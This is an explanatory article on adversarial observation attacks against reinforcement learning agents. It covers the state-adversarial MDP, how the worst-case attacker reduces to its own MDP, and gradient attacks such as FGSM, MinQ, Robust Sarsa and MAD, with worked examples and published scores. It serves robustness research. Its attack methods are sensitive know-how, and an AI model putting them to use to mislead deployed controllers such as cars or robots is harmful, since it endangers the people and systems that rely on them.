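# Learned optimal adversaries: observation attacks on reinforcement learning agents as a reinforcement learning problem

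## What is an observation attack on a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An observation attack targets an agent that has already been trained. The attacker changes the numbers or pixels the agent receives, by an amount small enough to pass for sensor error, without changing the environment itself. The agent then chooses an action based on the altered observations, but the action affects the real environment as usual.

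Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate the danger with a car that gets its position from GPS and plans a route to a goal. If the reading is slightly off and the controller doesn't allow for error, the route may run into a wall. Either a poor receiver or an attacker who forges the signal could cause the error. The same mathematics covers both cases, because the attacker represents the worst error the sensor could make within a stated limit.

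### The car as a decision problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a task in which an agent acts in a series of steps. It has five parts, $(S, A, R, p, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, where a state describes the true situation at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. $A$ is the set of actions, such as steering angles. The transition function $p(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each step, such as +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting the wall and 0 otherwise. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

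A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Theorists work with the discounted sum of rewards, while experiments usually report the undiscounted sum.

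Two further functions measure how good a situation is. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The Q function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next step and everything after it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

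Suppose the car has a wall close on its right. At its true position, steering left has a Q value of 0.7 and steering right has a Q value of −0.9. A single false GPS reading does not change these values, but it can make the policy steer right, because right would be the better turn at the reported position. This mistake lowers the expected return by 1.6.

### Two ways to train an agent

In deep reinforcement learning a neural network represents the policy, the Q function or both. Two algorithms recur in work on observation attacks.

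The deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a Q value for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training uses stored steps $(s, a, r, s')$ to move the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. DQN suits tasks with a small set of actions, such as joystick moves.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) belongs to the policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of steps. A second network estimates the value function, and the gap between what an action brought and what that network predicted is the action's advantage, $A$. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep any one update from going too far, PPO maximizes the average of

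$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}$$

so that pushing the ratio $\rho$ past the clipping threshold $c$ in the profitable direction earns nothing more. Policy-based methods fit continuous actions naturally, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, and so PPO is a common choice for robots.

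Both algorithms learn from sampled steps without requiring the transition function, so they can train an attacker as well as the agent it attacks.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and may do. The agent under attack is called the victim. Its policy is frozen, so it does not learn during the attack, and the attacker played no part in its training. Each step then runs as follows.

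1. The environment is in the true state $s$.
2. The attacker picks a false state $\hat{s}$ from a permitted set $B(s)$.
3. The victim receives $\hat{s}$ and draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$.
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from $s$, according to $p(\cdot|s,a)$.

Zhang and colleagues gave this arrangement its name in 2020: the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with one addition, the perturbation set $B(s)$. Without such a limit the problem can become trivial, since an attacker who may show anything can simply hide the world. The usual choice is

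$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every coordinate } i\}$$

which mathematicians call a ball in the maximum norm, with $\varepsilon$ as the budget. If the car's reading consists of two coordinates in metres and $\varepsilon$ is 2, the attacker may report any point in a square four metres wide with the car at its centre. The limit applies to each coordinate separately and starts afresh at every step, so the attacker can spend all of it on every coordinate, every time.

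A small budget can do more damage to a reinforcement learning agent than to an image classifier. Mislabeling one picture is a single mistake, but a wrong action puts the agent in a different state, where it must act again, perhaps on another false observation. Both *ARB4WM* (2026) and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identify this build-up of errors as the difference from supervised learning. However, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) explains that a false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. For example, a wrong position may do no harm when a car is on an empty, straight road, but the same error just before a junction may ruin the whole journey.

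Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access has the victim's network and its parameters, and can compute how the output changes with each input number. With black-box access, the attacker sees only which action the victim takes after each observation. Some black-box attackers train a substitute network to imitate the victim, attack the substitute, and hope that the same perturbation works on the original. In either case, the attacker in the SA-MDP knows the true state. This assumption favours the attacker, and a real forger of GPS signals might not know the true state.

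Observation attacks are easy to confuse with three related kinds of attack. An attack on the dynamics changes the effects of the agent's actions, as when ice lengthens a car's braking distance. An attack on the actions changes the agent's command before it is carried out, so that a steering angle of 10 degrees reaches the wheels as 12. In the third kind, an opponent takes its own actions in the environment, like a second driver who cuts in, and the victim observes that driver correctly. The term "robust reinforcement learning" adds to the confusion because in many papers it means robustness to changed dynamics.

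### The test beds and their scores

Most experiments use one of two families of tasks. The first is simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine. The observation is a list of numbers describing the robot's posture and motion, the actions are continuous motor commands, and the reward comes mostly from moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and Ant has four legs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained PPO agents on all four in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). They measured the agents' average score over 50 episodes, first undisturbed and then with random noise of size up to $\varepsilon$ added to every observation.

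| Task | Numbers in the observation | Budget ε | Score, undisturbed | Score, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 |

The budget applies to observations rescaled to a common range, so the same $\varepsilon$ works for both angles and speeds. A robot's score is meaningful only relative to its own undisturbed score. In these tasks, a small positive score typically means that the robot stalled or fell, and a large negative score that it travelled backwards. Scores also vary widely for the same robot. Ant's loss of 426 points under noise is smaller than the standard deviation of either of its two scores (758 and 1005), so the table gives little evidence that random noise harms Ant. Noise is therefore a useful baseline, and a disturbance counts as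 an attack only if it does clearly more damage than noise with the same budget.

The second family is Atari video games. The observation is an image, or usually a few consecutive images stacked together, since a single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. The actions are joystick moves, and performance is measured by the game's own score. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues rescaled pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 1/255, which is one step of brightness on an ordinary screen and too little for a person to notice. An ordinary DQN agent won Pong by the maximum margin of 21 points when undisturbed and lost by 21 under an attack that used the network's gradients. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the attack reduced the score from 34 to 0, and in Bank Heist from about 1308 to 56.

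However, the lowest possible score is −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway. Once an attack reduces the victim's score to that minimum, a stronger attack can't lower it further, so both get the same score. The robot tasks leave more room for scores to fall, which makes them better suited to comparing strong attackers.

Researchers have studied observation attacks for most of a decade, and Wu and colleagues count them among the most thoroughly explored attacks on reinforcement learning agents. But Schott and colleagues, whose survey now includes work from 2026, describe the software libraries for testing robustness in reinforcement learning as young and immature compared with those for image classifiers. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) found no widely adopted benchmark and no defence that works everywhere. They built a testing library and ran 192 combinations of attack and defence on a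 lunar lander and a motorway simulator. Some common defences hurt the agent more than the attacks did. The attacks in the library all use gradients and are computed afresh for each observation. None of them learns from what happens next in the episode, so a good result there only shows robustness against fairly short-sighted attackers.

### Two sources of weakness

Zhang and colleagues (2021) give two reasons why a competent agent fails under such small changes, and each needs a different remedy.

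One source of vulnerability is the agent's neural network. To play Pong, the network must extract the ball's position and velocity from the image. Image classifiers are known to make errors when their input is changed in tiny, well-chosen ways, and a policy network has the same flaw. It can compute the wrong features from an image that still plainly shows the ball. Zhang and colleagues call this the vulnerability of the function approximator, because the network approximates a function from observations to actions or values.

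The other cause remains when there is no network at all. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate it in a gridworld, a small board of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Reaching the target earns +1 and ends the game; each encounter with a trap costs 1. The policy is a plain table with the best move for every cell, computed exactly, so no feature can go wrong. Undisturbed, the agent walks to the target. The attacker may report one of the four neighbouring cells in place of the true one, and that is enough to drive the agent into a trap again and again, for ever. The sum of rewards falls without limit. (The discounted return does have a floor: at the $\gamma$ of 0.9 used here, a trap on every single step would add up to −10.)

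Every entry in that table is right for its own cell, but neighbouring cells can require opposite moves, and the policy chooses its move from the reported cell alone. The car has the same problem if the correct turn at one junction leads into a wall at the next. A better network cannot help, because the reading it receives is a valid description of some other place.

An even smaller example, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, has three states and two actions. The policy that is best without an attacker gets no reward once the attacker reports the wrong states, because each false report triggers the wrong action. A policy that picks its actions at random does better under this attack, because it ignores the reports and still gets some reward.

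Most real agents presumably have both weaknesses, in proportions that depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues think the network is the more likely cause in Atari games, which fits the small budget, since changing the brightness by one step does not move the ball. The cause is less clear in the robot tasks, because a shift of 0.15 in every coordinate may describe a posture that the robot could really be in. In that case, even a flawless network could not detect the attack from that one observation.

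An agent can use earlier observations to fill in information missing from the current one. Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with a small memory of past observations, and it collected nearly the full reward on the same board against the same attacker. Training a network to respond smoothly to small input changes addresses the first weakness, but it doesn't directly help a policy that treats every observation as accurate.

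## Why is finding the worst perturbation itself a reinforcement learning problem?

Driving an agent into a trap repeatedly takes planning. If the nearest trap is several cells away, the first false readings do no immediate harm and only bring the agent closer. The attacker has to weigh the immediate effect of a reading against where it leaves the agent afterwards, which is the same kind of choice the agent faced when it learned to reach the target. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, formalized this similarity by showing that an attacker facing a frozen victim has an MDP of its own to solve. Zhang and colleagues proved the result for the SA-MDP in 2020, and the learned attack they published a year later relies on it.

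### The adversary's MDP

An SA-MDP is the tuple $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$. The attacker is a separate function $\nu$ that maps each state $s$ to a false state $\hat{s} = \nu(s)$ in $B(s)$.

A frozen victim turns each observation into an action with fixed probabilities, much as the environment turns each action into a next state with fixed probabilities. The adversary's MDP describes the two combined as one system, which takes an observation from the attacker and returns a next state and a reward.

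Its states are the true states, which the attacker can see. The actions available in state $s$ are the observations in $B(s)$. The transition probabilities average over what the victim might do:

$$\hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\, p(s'|s,a)$$

Suppose the car has a wall close on its right, and steering right hits the wall half the time while steering left never does. The chance of a crash is 10% if a reading makes the car steer right with probability 0.2, and 45% if a reading raises that probability to 0.9.

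Whenever the victim receives a reward $r$, the attacker receives $-r$. On average, showing $\hat{s}$ in state $s$ therefore earns the attacker

$$\hat{r}(s,\hat{s}) = -\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, R(s,a,s')$$

If a crash costs the car 1 and nothing else on this step brings a reward, the two readings are worth 0.1 and 0.45 to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues write the reward separately for each next state, because two different actions may lead to the same place and pay differently:

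$$\hat{R}(s,\hat{s},s') = -\frac{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a)}$$

This is the negative of the victim's average reward over the actions that could have led from $s$ to $s'$. Averaging it over $s'$ gives back the simpler formula.

The attacker must also keep to $B(s)$. Russo and Proutiere simply leave all other observations out of the action set. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker show any state, but give it a reward $C$ for each forbidden one, so low that breaking the limit never pays. If $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards in the victim's task, it is enough that

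$$C < \frac{\gamma\, r_{\min} - r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

An attacker who breaks the limit gets $C$ and then at most $-r_{\min}$ on every later step, while one who keeps to it gets at least $-r_{\max}$ on every step. When $C$ is below the bound, any attacker who breaks the limit therefore ends up with less than any attacker who keeps to it.

The problem becomes simpler if the victim is deterministic, always taking the same action after the same observation. Russo and Proutiere show that the attacker's Q value for a false reading is then the negative of the victim's Q value, under the attack, for the action that the reading triggers, so two readings that trigger the same action are worth the same to the attacker. In effect, the attacker can choose only among the actions that the policy takes somewhere in $B(s)$. An attacker who intercepts the commands themselves does not have this restriction.

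### The lowest return an attacker can force

The attacker maximizes minus the victim's return, which is the same as minimizing the victim's return. The victim's value under the strongest attack, $\tilde{V}$, therefore satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

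Value iteration is a standard way to solve such an equation. It starts with any guess, such as zero for every state, and puts it into the right-hand side to get new values. It then repeats this step with the new values until they stop changing. One pass over all the states is called a sweep.

In this example, a robot works near a drop, with $\gamma = 0.9$. State A is the safe area and state E is the edge. In A, the attacker can use false readings to make the robot stay (reward 1, back to A), slip (reward 0, back to A) or wander (reward 0.9, on to E). In E, it can make the robot step back (reward 1, to A) or jump (reward −10, end of the episode). The false readings describe places that the robot never visits, so the calculation needs only the values of A and E.

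Without an attacker, the robot stays in A and steps back from E. It earns 1 on every step, so both states are worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. With the attacker, value iteration from zero goes as follows. Each cell under an action holds the reward plus 0.9 times the next state's value from the previous sweep.

| Sweep | Stay | Slip | Wander | Value of A | Back | Jump | Value of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
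| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | **0** | 1 | −10 | **−10** |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −8.1 | **−8.1** | 1 | −10 | **−10** |
| 3 | −6.29 | −7.29 | −8.1 | **−8.1** | −6.29 | −10 | **−10** |

In the first sweep the attacker looks only one step ahead, and slipping seems to be the worst outcome in A. By the second sweep the value of E has fallen to −10, so wandering is worth $0.9 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8.1$. The third sweep changes nothing, so the values solve the equation.

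The optimal adversary makes the robot wander in A and jump in E. Starting in A, the robot's return falls from 10 to −8.1. The attack lowers the robot's reward by only 0.1 on the first step, since wandering earns almost as much as staying, and nearly all of the damage comes on the next step. An attacker who minimized each immediate reward would make the robot slip forever, leaving it with a return of 0.

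The attacker's best choice also depends on the discount $\gamma$. Wandering and then jumping gives $0.9 - 10\gamma$, which is below zero only if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.09. With a smaller $\gamma$, the attacker would do best to keep the robot slipping. The rewards in this example run from −10 to 1, so any penalty $C$ below −100 would keep the attacker within its limits.

### Why the calculation settles on one answer

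Value iteration works on every problem of this kind, because each sweep brings any two guesses closer together. Take two guesses at the values, $U$ and $W$, that differ by at most $d$ in any state, and apply one sweep to both. For a given reading the rewards are the same and cancel, which leaves $\gamma$ times an average of the differences between $U$ and $W$. That is at most $\gamma d$. The minimum doesn't spoil this: if two lists of numbers differ by at most $\gamma d$ in every entry, their smallest entries also differ by at most $\gamma d$. In symbols, with $\mathcal{L}$ for one sweep and the double bars for the largest difference over all states,

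$$\|\mathcal{L}U - \mathcal{L}W\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|U - W\|_\infty$$

Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction has exactly one solution and that repeated sweeps approach it from any starting guess. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the error shrinks to a tenth within 22 sweeps. The robot's problem needed only two sweeps because the worst path is two steps long.

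The solution also gives the attack, which is to show the observation that attains the minimum in each state. Choosing at random between observations would not do more damage, because it gives an average of their values, which is never lower than the lowest one. Remembering the past would not help either, since what happens next depends only on the true state and the observation shown now. A deterministic, memoryless attacker can therefore do as much damage as any other, and the same attacker is the worst from every starting state. There may be more than one such attacker, because two observations can tie. The victim has no such guarantee, since Zhang and colleagues found an SA-MDP in which no memoryless policy is the best one in every state.

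An optimal attack can be hard to compute even when we know it exists. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of states, observations and actions. This helps an attacker in a board game with a hundred cells, but much less in robotics, where the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the observation. An attacker who considered just three values for each of the 11 numbers in Hopper's observation (unchanged, or moved up or down by the full budget) would have $3^{11}$, or 177,147, readings to compare in every state. For Ant, with 111 numbers, the count has 53 digits. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, warn that training an attacker directly on this MDP may become intractable in a large state space.

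### Attacks on agents without a network

The attacker can solve its MDP exactly on a small board, such as the gridworld of Zhang and colleagues (2021). The states are the cells of the board, and the attacker's reward is 1 whenever the agent enters a trap and -1 if the agent reaches the target. The solution is a table, like the agent's own policy, that lists the false report to make in each cell.

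Zhang and colleagues give the agent's reward under this attack as minus infinity, which is the undiscounted total. With their discount of 0.9, an agent that keeps stepping out of a trap and back in, and so enters it on every second step, gets only

$$-1 - 0.9^2 - 0.9^4 - \dots = \frac{-1}{1-0.81} \approx -5.3$$

counted from the first trap. The difference is more than a technicality, because the contraction argument needs $\gamma$ to be below 1. Without discounting, the agent's value would keep falling from sweep to sweep and the calculation would never settle. (A fixed limit on the length of the episode also solves this.)

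The choice of discount can change which attack is worst. Suppose an attacker can either cause one fall, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode, or send the agent into a trap on every second step, for a reward of −1 each time. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the fall is worse, at −10 against −5.3 for the traps. Over 100 steps without discounting, which is how experiments usually report scores, the traps are worse, with a total of −50. They are also worse at $\gamma = 0.99$, where their discounted total is about −50. An attacker that is optimal in theory may therefore not produce the lowest possible score if its discount is too steep.

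McMahan and colleagues solved a similar problem with a 20-step limit and no such discounting problem. Their agent crosses a 10-by-10 board from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and 1 for each further step there, and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible return is 3. The attacker may interfere only in two regions near the other corners of the board; everywhere else, $B(s)$ contains only the true state. The optimal observation attack still lowers the return to −100, equivalent to five steps into lava.

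On the same board, an attacker who could replace the agent's moves reached −160. The gap probably arises because false observations cannot make the agent take a move that its policy never makes, and a policy that heads for the bottom-right corner rarely needs to move up or left.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes finitely many states, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously, and the minimum over $B(s)$ may then not exist. For example, a car's chance of steering into a wall might climb towards certainty as the reported distance approaches two metres, but drop to zero at exactly two metres. The attacker can always do better by reporting a distance slightly closer to two metres, so no reading is best. It can still get as close to the worst case as it likes. This problem does not arise for a deterministic victim with finitely many actions, such as a DQN agent, because the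 attacker then has only finitely many outcomes to choose from.

The more serious loss is the guarantee that value iteration finds the minimum. It doesn't apply in practice because a table with a row for every posture of a robot would be too large to store, so a neural network has to represent the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the attackers they trained.

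The reduction fails for a different reason when the victim has memory. Suppose the car averages its last two position readings. The effect of a false reading now depends on the one before it, so the true state and the current reading no longer determine the probabilities of the next state, and $\hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s})$ has no single value. McMahan and colleagues fix this by adding the contents of the victim's memory to the attacker's state. An optimal attack then exists again, but it has to specify what to do for each combination of true state and memory. The number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the memory. A victim that remembers three readings, each of which could be any of 100 cells, has a million possible memories.

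In practice, the attacker can have its own memory instead of reading the victim's. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, for both the victim and the attacker. Atari agents that see a few stacked frames are a borderline case. They count as memoryless if the attacker can alter the whole stack afresh at every step. If it can alter only the newest frame, its earlier changes stay in the stack and become part of the attacker's state.

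The victim's policy $\pi$ must also stay fixed. If the victim keeps learning during the attack, $\pi$ changes and so do the attacker's transition probabilities, so a perturbation that was the worst before the change may be harmless after it.

The perturbation set must also be fixed, meaning that what the attacker may show now cannot depend on what it showed earlier. Suppose the attacker of the robot near the drop can falsify only one reading in the whole episode. In A, its best choice is to make the robot slip at once, which leaves a return of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Luring the robot to the edge would use up the only forgery, and the robot would then see its true position and step back, for a return of 9.9. With two forgeries, the attacker can both lure the robot to the edge and make it jump, and the return is −8.1. The right reading to show in A therefore depends on how many forgeries remain.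 Adding that number to the attacker's state restores the reduction but makes the MDP larger.

Some limits within a single step don't need this fix. McMahan and colleagues split each step into four moments, at which an attacker might change the state, the observation, the action or the reward. They let the permitted changes depend on what has already happened in that step. The attacker's problem is still an MDP because its state includes those events.

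A limit on how suspicious the attack looks over a whole run can make randomness useful to the attacker. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) studies this case for attacks on the victim's actions. The optimal attack there is still memoryless, but it chooses at random, and deterministic attacks are in general worse for the attacker. If a damaging perturbation is too conspicuous to use every time, the attacker can mix it with a harmless one and use up its allowance exactly, whereas a fixed choice may leave part of the allowance unused. The argument against randomness above doesn't apply here because it was based only on the victim's value, and the attacker must now also limit how suspicious the attack looks.

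Value iteration also requires full knowledge of $p$, $R$ and $\pi$. An attacker without that knowledge can run the victim, show it false observations, and record the true state, the false state, the negated reward and the next state. Each recorded reward is a random sample with mean $\hat{r}(s,\hat{s})$, and an algorithm such as PPO can learn an attack from these records alone. The search for the worst perturbation then becomes reinforcement learning rather than a calculation from a known model. Russo and Proutiere regard this as the more realistic case, since the attacker needs neither the victim's network nor a model of the environment. McMahan and colleagues add that, for finite problems, the number of samples required is also polynomial. The attacker needs many episodes against the same frozen policy and must see the true state. If it sees only part of that state, the problem is partially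 observable, and a memoryless attack may no longer be the best.

An attacker may find the reward harder to obtain than the state. Someone who forges GPS signals might be able to follow a car's position, but would be unlikely to know the reward function used to train it. That attacker has to invent a substitute, such as a reward of 1 for every collision. The resulting attack would be the worst one as measured by the substitute, but it could leave the car with a higher return than an attack trained on the real reward.

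## What do hand-designed gradient attacks miss?

An attacker with white-box access doesn't need those episodes, because it can use the victim's network to calculate whether to raise or lower each input number. Papers on learned observation attacks use these gradient attacks as baselines. Because the victim's return is hard to compute, each gradient attack optimizes a single-step objective instead.

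### Making the preferred action less likely

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, borrowed their objective from attacks on image classifiers, which lower the probability of the correct label. A policy has no correct label. They used the victim's preferred action in the true state instead, on the assumption that a well-trained agent prefers good actions. Later papers call this attack MinBest:

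$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \pi(a^+|\hat{s}), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_a \pi(a|s)$$

To search for $\hat{s}$, Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let $J(\hat{s}) = -\log \pi(a^+|\hat{s})$, which rises as the preferred action becomes less likely. The attacker computes the slope of $J$ for every input number at the true state, then moves each number by the full budget in whichever direction raises $J$:

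$$\hat{s} = s + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big)$$

If $J$ were linear, the perturbation would raise it by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, the most possible within the budget. The sum has one term per input number, which helps explain why agents with image inputs are such easy targets. The Atari agents in these experiments received four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the average absolute slope is 0.1, a budget of 0.001 raises $J$ by 2.8 and divides the probability of the preferred action by about 17. With the same average slope, a budget of 0.075 over Hopper's 11 numbers raises $J$ by only 0.08.

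Across four games and three training algorithms, attacks with a budget of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. Storing the image in the usual 8-bit format rounds away a change that small, so a real attacker would have to alter the numbers after that step.

A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q value, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the action unchanged, and the gradient is zero. To compute a useful gradient, Huang and colleagues turned the Q values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes $\pi(a|s)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The agent itself still played deterministically.

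FGSM takes a single step. In 2020, Korkmaz proposed a variant that takes several steps and carries part of the previous movement, $v$, into the next one. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the attacker as computing the gradient at $\hat{s} + \mu v$, a little ahead of the current point $\hat{s}$, where $\mu$ sets how much of $v$ to keep. Momentum improves the search, but the attack still has the same objective as MinBest.

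### Steering towards the action with the lowest Q value

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst one more likely. A car that no longer steers left may simply go straight on instead of turning into the wall. They defined the worst action as the one with the lowest Q value in the true state, and made that action more likely. The general form of this attack is known as MinQ, or the critic attack, after the critic, a value network that some algorithms train alongside the policy:

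$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Pattanaik and colleagues used the gradient only to choose a direction. They then tried several distances along it and kept the perturbation that led to the action with the lowest Q value. This selection seems to matter a good deal, because on two small control tasks even random perturbations selected this way did more damage than Huang and colleagues' attack.

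For continuous actions, the original method mistakenly evaluated the Q function in the false state $\hat{s}$, although the victim's action takes effect in the true state $s$. Zhang and colleagues corrected this in 2020. Their corrected attack, which minimizes $Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$, worked better.

The attack still depends on a good Q network, and PPO trains only a value function. Minimizing $V(\hat{s})$ instead works poorly because it finds a false state that looks bad rather than one that triggers a bad action. A reading that places the car right beside a wall has a low value, but it makes the car steer away from that wall. Against a Walker2d agent, this version lowered the score only from 4620 to 4589, less than random noise did.

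Robust Sarsa (RS), from the same 2020 paper, fills the gap by training a new Q network for the frozen victim. The attacker records the victim's ordinary steps $(s, a, r, s', a')$, whose initials give Sarsa its name, and minimizes

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \approx a_i} \big[Q(s_i,\hat{a}) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

The first sum makes each estimate agree with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes the network if a slight change of action changes its estimate sharply. Without this penalty, the gradient might follow a quirk of the network instead of a real drop in return. The attacker then runs MinQ with this network, which reduced the same Walker2d agent's return to 914. RS therefore requires training, although it learns a value estimate rather than an attack.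 For their comparisons in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun and colleagues trained 30 such networks and reported the strongest result.

### Changing the action as much as possible

The maximal action difference attack (MAD, or MaxDiff) needs no Q function at all. It looks for the observation that changes the victim's action probabilities the most:

$$\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

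$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a robot trained with PPO, it reduces to a weighted squared distance between the motor commands for $s$ and $\hat{s}$. That distance is at its minimum, zero, at the true state, so the gradient there is also zero and gives the search no starting direction. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding random noise to the search.

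They based MAD on a theorem that limits how much damage an attack can do:

$$\max_s \big[V^\pi(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] \max |R|$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of actions. If no permitted observation changes the policy much, no attack can do much damage. The theorem does not imply that a large change in the policy does much damage. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha$ is 182 times the largest reward. The victim can never lose more than 20 times the largest reward, so the bound is uninformative once the distance exceeds 0.11.

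### What the victim loses later

MinBest and MAD take no account of what an action leads to. MinQ and RS do, through the Q function, and Pattanaik and colleagues argued that the value function already contains the information about the worst sequence of actions. However, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the victim gets if it takes $a$ now and sees the truth from then on. If the attack continues at full strength, the same action is worth less:

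$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[V^\pi(s') - \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

The bracketed term is the further loss the attacker can cause from the next state onwards. MinQ omits this term, so it does not account for some states being easier to attack than others.

Because of that omission, MinQ misses the best attack on the robot near the drop. In the safe area A, the victim's Q values are 10 for staying, 9 for slipping and $0.9 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.9$ for wandering to the edge. MinQ picks the action with the lowest value, so it makes the robot slip. The value of 9 assumes that the robot will then act without interference, but the robot is back in A on the next step, where MinQ makes it slip again, and this repeats for ever. The robot's return is 0, whereas the optimal attack lowers it to −8.1.

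The attacker can lower the value of A by 18.1 and the value of the edge, E, by 20. The difference of 1.9, discounted by one step, makes wandering worth 1.71 more to the attacker, which exceeds the 0.9 by which slipping looked better. MinQ would choose correctly in E, where jumping has the lowest Q value, but the robot never reaches E.

RS would fail in the same way, because a perfectly trained RS network learns the same Q values. MinBest and MAD might succeed by luck. They rate slipping and wandering equally, because both completely replace the robot's preferred action of staying in A.

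MinQ would be optimal if the attacker sent no more false readings after the current one. To account for later false readings, the attacker can measure the Q values again while the MinQ attack is running. In A they are now 1 for staying, 0 for slipping and −8.1 for wandering, because the attack will make the robot jump once it reaches the edge. Applying MinQ to these new values gives the optimal attack. Repeating these two steps is called policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, and ordinary MinQ is its first round. With exact Q values and an exact search, even the first round never gives the victim a higher return than it would get without an attack.

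### The counterexamples

Sun and colleagues prove in an appendix that none of the usual heuristics is always optimal. They sort the heuristics into four classes: MinBest, MaxWorst (make the worst action as likely as possible), MinQ and MaxDiff. They count an objective as always optimal only if every attack that solves it is an optimal adversary, in every MDP and against every victim, and they construct a counterexample for each class.

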